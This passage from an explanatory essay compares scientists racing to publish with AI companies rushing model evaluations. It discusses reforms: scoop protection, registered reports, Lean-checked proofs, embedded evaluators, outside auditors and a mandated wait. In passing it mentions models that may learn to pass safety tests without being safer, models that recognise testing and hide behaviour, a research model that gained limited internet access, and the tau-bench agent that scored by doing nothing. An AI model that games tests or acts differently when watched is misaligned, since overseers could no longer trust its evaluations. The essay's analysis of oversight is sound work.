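More time with an old test also doesn't help once models reach its maximum score. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking problems, with 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that its existing hacking tests could no longer track progress. Building harder ones can be expensive. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a test in which models would find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws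 for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Secrecy also limits tests for biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 did not cross its higher threshold for such weapons, but admitted substantial uncertainty. It only partly understood who might try to build one and what help they would need, in part because it could not access restricted information, which another week of testing the model would not have provided.

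The evaluation methods may also be too immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training made a model safer or merely taught it to do well on those tests. In the second case, more testing would measure the model's test performance more precisely without showing whether it is safer.

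Rivalry may still contribute to these problems indirectly. If companies replace their models every few months, researchers have less time to develop a method before the next model makes it obsolete. A slower pace across the industry could help, but postponing a single launch by a month would do little.

### Companies that did wait

Some AI companies slowed down in 2026 despite competition. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

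Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists delaying the model Mythos among the steps that helped safety but cost the company commercially. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his full list, which also includes strong safeguards against biological misuse. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

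These decisions are good evidence that a company in a race can sometimes stop, but weaker evidence about whether it will finish its tests before a launch. OpenAI's pauses interrupted work on models still in development, and the one in September began less than three weeks after the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, when it may have had less to lose by waiting. That pause also followed an incident that had already exposed a danger, which is a reason to wait that a company doesn't have when its hurried tests find nothing.

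Formal commitments to wait have also weakened. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for removing from its safety policy a promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that a company can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if it has one of the most advanced models. If he is right, Anthropic would lose some influence over safety as well as sales if it fell behind, so even a company that cares about safety has a reason to keep its launch date.

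## Reforms that slow the race or check its results

As Amodei's defence of keeping pace suggests, a company or scientist who slows down alone loses ground to rivals who don't. Journals have tried to solve this problem for more than a decade, mostly by changing what scientists gain from being first or when they have to commit to a plan. AI companies have begun to let outsiders check their claims, and Amodei now wants the law to make every leading company wait.

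### Rewarding the team that comes second

Scientists have less reason to hurry if losing a race does them less harm. The biology journal *eLife* offers scoop protection, which means it doesn't penalise a paper because somebody published a similar one a few weeks or months earlier. Marder (2017) explained the policy in *Beyond scoops to best practices*, writing that many scientists knew researchers who, fearing a rival, had rushed out a study before doing all the necessary controls. In 2020 the journal stressed in *Publishing in the time of COVID-19* that this protection also covers rivals' preprints, which many authors post to establish priority.

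In January 2018, *PLOS Biology* set a six-month limit for a scooped team to submit its own paper after the rival's paper or preprint appears. Its editorial *The importance of being second* (2018) argues that two teams working in parallel support a result better than a costly replication afterwards. PLOS extended the policy to all its journals in 2020, according to its *Making strides in research reporting* (2021). In *Strength in numbers* (2020), *Nature Communications* announced a looser version in which editors decide what delay is reasonable. EMBO's *New policies on preprints and extended scooping protection* describes a rule shared by 17 journals that gives authors four months from the day they first post their preprint.

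PLOS's six-month limit is about right, if scientists' own estimates are a guide. In Hill and Stein's survey experiment, respondents expected to take 17 months if a rival was unlikely and 11 if one was almost certain. A scientist who planned a careful 17-month project and lost the race after 11 months could still finish it just within the limit.

Hill and Stein's formula for when to stop working suggests how much a larger reward for finishing second could help. If there is an even chance that a rival's project got under way, the pressure to stop early is about six times as strong when the loser gets nothing as when the loser gets 79 percent of the winner's reward, which is roughly what scooped teams get in citations. Most of the remaining loss comes from publishing in a less prominent journal, so scoop protection addresses the main problem. But it does little for a team that was hoping to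 publish in a famous journal without such a policy.

In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) simulated scientists who copy whatever strategy succeeds. Larger rewards for second place weakened the trend towards small samples. But according to Lab Manager's *Reforming the 'Scoop' System That Hurts Science*, they also led some of the simulated scientists to keep working on questions that several others had already answered, so the population as a whole investigated fewer questions.

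The evidence from real journals is thin. In a blog post also called *The importance of being second*, PLOS reported that its editors had found the scooped papers thorough and of high quality, but it gave no figures. Nobody seems to have published data on how many teams use the policy, or whether they work longer because of it. One encouraging story comes from *Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped*, in which the biologist Jin-Soo Kim recalls being pleased to hear that *PLOS Biology* had accepted a paper by Jacob Corn, whom Kim's team had beaten to the result. The Protein Data Bank could provide a better test by showing whether teams took longer over their structures after their usual journals adopted the policy.

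Rewarding second papers generously could also encourage teams to read a rival's paper and quickly assemble a copy. PLOS Biology's *Journal Information* addresses this by requiring the second paper to be at least as rigorous as the first and ruling out preliminary "placeholder" studies.

Giving runners-up more credit is less beneficial if the total amount of credit is fixed. Hill and Stein conclude that scientists might then invest less in starting projects, which could outweigh the gain in quality, as the legal scholar Lisa Larrimore Ouellette notes in a review for Jotwell. In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who turns out to have no rival receives the first prize, so shifting credit from that prize to runners-up makes every project less attractive.

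Governments can instead fund research where being first matters less. SIEPR's policy brief recommends collaborative projects such as the structural genomics consortia, whose members share credit more equally. The American programme behind them cost nearly $1 billion between 2000 and 2015, and the consortia contributed about a fifth of the structures in the archive, according to Hill and Stein. This approach suits work that researchers can divide up in advance, such as cataloguing proteins.

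Scoop protection does not prevent lucky results or selective reporting, since a team with plenty of time can still publish only its best finding. It also works only where an editor controls the reward, and no editor can promise that the second AI company to pass a famous test will get as much press coverage as the first.

### Making each study cost more to start

The simulation also supports making studies take more work to set up, though this sounds perverse. For example, a researcher might have to register her plan or get critics to examine it before she collects any data.

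An example with invented numbers shows why this could help. A sample of 100 students has about an 85 percent chance of detecting a modest real effect, and a sample of 25 has about a 32 percent chance. Suppose a researcher can test one student a day and every effect she looks for is real.

| Set-up time per study | Sample size | Studies in 1,000 days | Positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 40 | 12.8 |
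| None | 100 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 100 days | 25 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 100 days | 100 | 5 | 4.3 |

If set-up takes no time, a researcher who wants as many positive results as possible should run small studies, even though they are less reliable. If each study takes 100 days to set up, large studies yield more positive results, because the researcher goes through set-up only 5 times instead of 8.

The table also shows that even with the better strategy, the researcher gets only a third as many positive results as before. The set-up time doesn't remove the advantage of speed in a race for one particular result, since a rival who settles for 25 students still finishes 75 days sooner. It discourages researchers from running many weak studies, which is a slightly different problem from rushing to be first.

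Rewarding negative results can undo the benefit. If a journal values a negative result as highly as a positive one, a researcher's reward depends only on how many studies she finishes. In both halves of the table, she finishes more with small samples (40 studies instead of 10, or 8 instead of 5), but about two thirds of those small studies would miss the effect. Tiokhin didn't expect this result, which he attributes in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* to the assumption that a publication earned the same reward whatever its statistical power. He concludes that the reform will backfire unless somebody also controls quality.

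In the example of the ten careful teams, publishing every negative result would have let readers tell true ideas from false ones because each team had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. A negative result from a study with only a 32 percent chance gives very little evidence that an idea is false.

Tiokhin and colleagues also conclude that journals that publish faster may encourage lower-quality work, because they let researchers turn quick studies into rewards even sooner.

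Training a leading AI model is enormously expensive, but this hasn't prevented selective reporting, because measuring the model again or entering another variant on Chatbot Arena is cheap. Singh and colleagues proposed a limit of three variants. This would make it harder to enter many variants and report only the best result, but it would not improve a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

### Committing to a plan before seeing the results

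Registered reports let journals reward negative results without encouraging weak studies. Scientists submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the scientists follow the plan. They can add analyses they thought of later if they label them as such. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and over 300 journals have adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

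The promise should also protect researchers from being scooped, since it doesn't depend on the result still being new when the data arrive. But they have to wait for reviewers before they can start, which gives a lead to rivals who skip that step.

*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison in which 56 percent of the main results in 71 registered reports were negative, compared with 4 percent in 152 ordinary articles from the same journals. The 4 percent figure is too low to reflect everything the scientists tried. Even if all their ideas had been true, studies with 80 percent power would have produced negative results 20 percent of the time. The 56 percent figure is harder to interpret, because scientists may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt.

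Registered reports seem to be at least as good in quality as ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty. But authors who choose to register may be more careful to begin with, and experiments that could rule this out are rare. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* reports that only 5 of 105 studies of reforms like these were randomised experiments.

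An AI developer could make a similar commitment by writing down, before it tests the finished model, which version it will test, which benchmarks it will report, how many runs it will average and which rival models it will include. These choices now change from launch to launch. For example, Anthropic averaged its scores on SWE-bench Verified over 5 runs for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 runs for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. There may have been good reasons for these changes, but outsiders can't tell whether a company made such a choice before or after seeing the scores.

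For safety tests, the plan should also say what would count as a bad result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers register how rare a failure their tests should be able to detect. A company that chose one in 1,000 would commit itself to about 3,000 runs, so it could not quietly stop at 500 because the launch was near.

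If Anthropic had registered a plan before surveying 16 of its employees, stating whom it would contact again about their answers and how it would treat unclear ones, readers would not have to wonder whether early results had influenced those decisions.

Timing is the main obstacle to preregistering tests, since a developer tests its model throughout training and already has a good idea of the scores by the end. Outsiders can avoid this by committing to a plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the risk that researchers will try different language models and settings until one gives the result they want. The study fixed its data, 11 configurations and analysis on 25 March 2026, after a trial on 14 existing models, and then ran everything on six models released later. A developer could come close to this by registering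 its plan before the final training run. If it worried about rivals seeing the plan, it could leave it with a third party until launch day.

Registering an evaluation plan in advance doesn't fix a flawed test. The agent that did nothing in tau-bench would still have scored 38 percent if its developers had registered every detail. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the people who built an evaluation registered its design before building it. Registering the design first would stop them from choosing tasks to suit a favoured model, but they could still make an honest mistake in the scoring.

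### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the strongest check before an announcement, and OpenAI has both skipped that check and used it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems.

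Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, and one message to Bloom would have cleared up the confusion. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, so rivalry also helped publicize the correction.

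On 4 December 2026 OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reported that this time the main result came with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics. Four days earlier, Anthropic had published results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers, also with proofs in Lean.

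A Lean user writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The test is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, however rushed they were. Readers can run the test themselves, so they don't have to trust the company.

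Lean's kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. If someone asks whether two cubes can add up to a third cube and forgets to require positive whole numbers, Lean will accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a valid answer, although it has nothing to do with Fermat's Last Theorem. Something similar happened in November 2025, when an AI system called Aristotle proved a version of Erdős's problem 124 in Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had left a key condition out of that version, making it much easier than the problem he had intended.

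A proof checker can't detect whether a result is new. If OpenAI had translated all ten of GPT-5's Erdős solutions into Lean, Lean's proof checker would presumably have accepted them, and the claim that the problems were unsolved would still have been false. Checking that requires searching the literature and asking specialists.

A correct theorem can also be less important than it sounds, and judging its importance takes expertise as well as a proof. Anthropic's main result, a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, might suggest that new American encryption standards were in danger. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the algorithm does not break the standards, though the panel expected such attacks to improve.

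Checking a result also doesn't settle who deserves credit for it. In *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves credit for humans.

Some mathematicians think the race does harm even when every proof is right. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that a solution is only a proxy for what mathematicians want, which is understanding. This objection is about the value of the results rather than their reliability. People can still study a correct proof for years after the race is over, but a company that already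 has its publicity has little reason to help them.

Few other claims about AI can be checked this rigorously. A program can confirm that a model's code passes a set of tests, but there is no formal proof that a model won't help somebody build a weapon.

### Evaluators inside the companies

For claims like that, the nearest substitute is an outsider who has enough access to judge the evidence and is free to report what they find. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers still couldn't tell whether the approval had changed anything.

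Outside evaluators got better terms that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

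A short delay in publishing a critical report could matter a great deal in a race. If the report comes out three weeks after a launch, most customers and journalists will already have formed their opinion of the model.

Redactions can also weaken a report. METR's November report on Anthropic lost most of its most informative evidence to them. Evaluators can limit the damage by saying how much the missing material mattered. In its early 2026 assessment of four companies, METR stated that nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Evaluators can also show readers which judgements they have to take on trust by marking where conclusions draw on evidence the public can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that it tries to do this.

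Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. This slightly overstates the similarity, since bank examiners work for a government agency and banks have to admit them, while METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic chose to admit.

Embedded evaluators are most useful for finding faults that repeating a test would miss. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that their distinctive job should be to judge whether the tests were good enough to support the claim, as METR did when it noticed that Anthropic's survey offered no answer lower than "below 50 percent". But evaluators can't make a model reveal behaviour it hides during tests, and they have no power to postpone a launch.

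### An auditor's score beside the company's

So far, companies have invited outsiders mostly to examine safety. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. Companies usually run the ordinary benchmarks in their launch charts themselves.

One proposal would extend outside testing to those scores. At least a week before a launch, the company would give an auditor access to the model and a list of benchmarks. The auditor would run the benchmarks with a standard test setup, and also with the company's own setup if the company wished. It would publish all the scores on launch day. Auditors would be nonprofits with several funders, so that none depended on a single company, and AI companies would hold no seats on their boards.

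ARC Prize already does much of this for one benchmark by publishing scores from both kinds of setup. Readers can then make a fair comparison, but some will still compare the wrong pair of scores, as many reports on GPT-6 Astra did.

A week's notice would also make it harder for a company to rush out a response to a rival's launch in two days. But the company would still choose the benchmarks, so it could run many in private and ask the auditor to confirm only its best results. To prevent this, the auditor would need a fixed list of benchmarks, or a plan the company had registered before seeing any scores. The auditor would also have to verify that the model it tested was the one customers received, which is difficult. In the case of Llama 4 Maverick, the tested and released models differed.

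Companies may refuse to take part, since vague scores often suit them. The European car safety programme Euro NCAP faced similar resistance when it began publishing crash-test ratings in 1997. Manufacturers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Car makers now take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. AI is harder to rate this way because a crash test stays useful for years, while a benchmark can become too easy for new models within months.

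### Making everyone wait

Structural biologists once had a custom that removed much of the need to hurry. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let it work out the structure without competition. Hill and Stein show that a rule like this would lead to the ideal amount of work in their model, because competition is useful while nobody knows who will manage to start the project, but a second team adds nothing after that. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

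Ouellette points out that such a rule can keep out a better team, and that formal agreements of this kind could break competition law. Both objections would be stronger in AI, where reserving a field for the first company to enter it would create a monopoly.

A compulsory wait avoids this by delaying every company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading AI companies, and let the government block risky training. The law would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

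The extra time would help with some tests. At 100 long runs a day, testers could do 6,000 in 60 days and would almost certainly see a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. They would also have time to try new scaffolds and read strange transcripts. But the wait would do little to address models that recognise when they are being tested, or dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

A 60-day wait before using a new model to build its successor would also leave much of the pressure to race in place. Suppose one company finishes a model on 1 March and its rival finishes on 8 March. The first could start using its model to build the next one on 30 April and the second on 7 May, so the first would keep its one-week lead. Each company would still have a reason to rush the work before the wait. Because the wait covers only this use of the model, it wouldn't necessarily delay a launch or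 the benchmark scores published with it.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators much more easily than start-ups can, so such rules could protect them from new competitors.

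The wait, though, would probably fall mainly on the companies at the front, since only they are likely to build a much stronger model, and a start-up far behind them would gain time to catch up. The rest of the plan could impose costs on any company that the law counts as a leading one. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Their support doesn't show whether the plan would keep newcomers out, because rivals who feared an unsafe race would support a slowdown, and so would established companies that wanted less competition. The definition of a leading company would be a better guide, because start-ups would avoid the costs only if the threshold were high.
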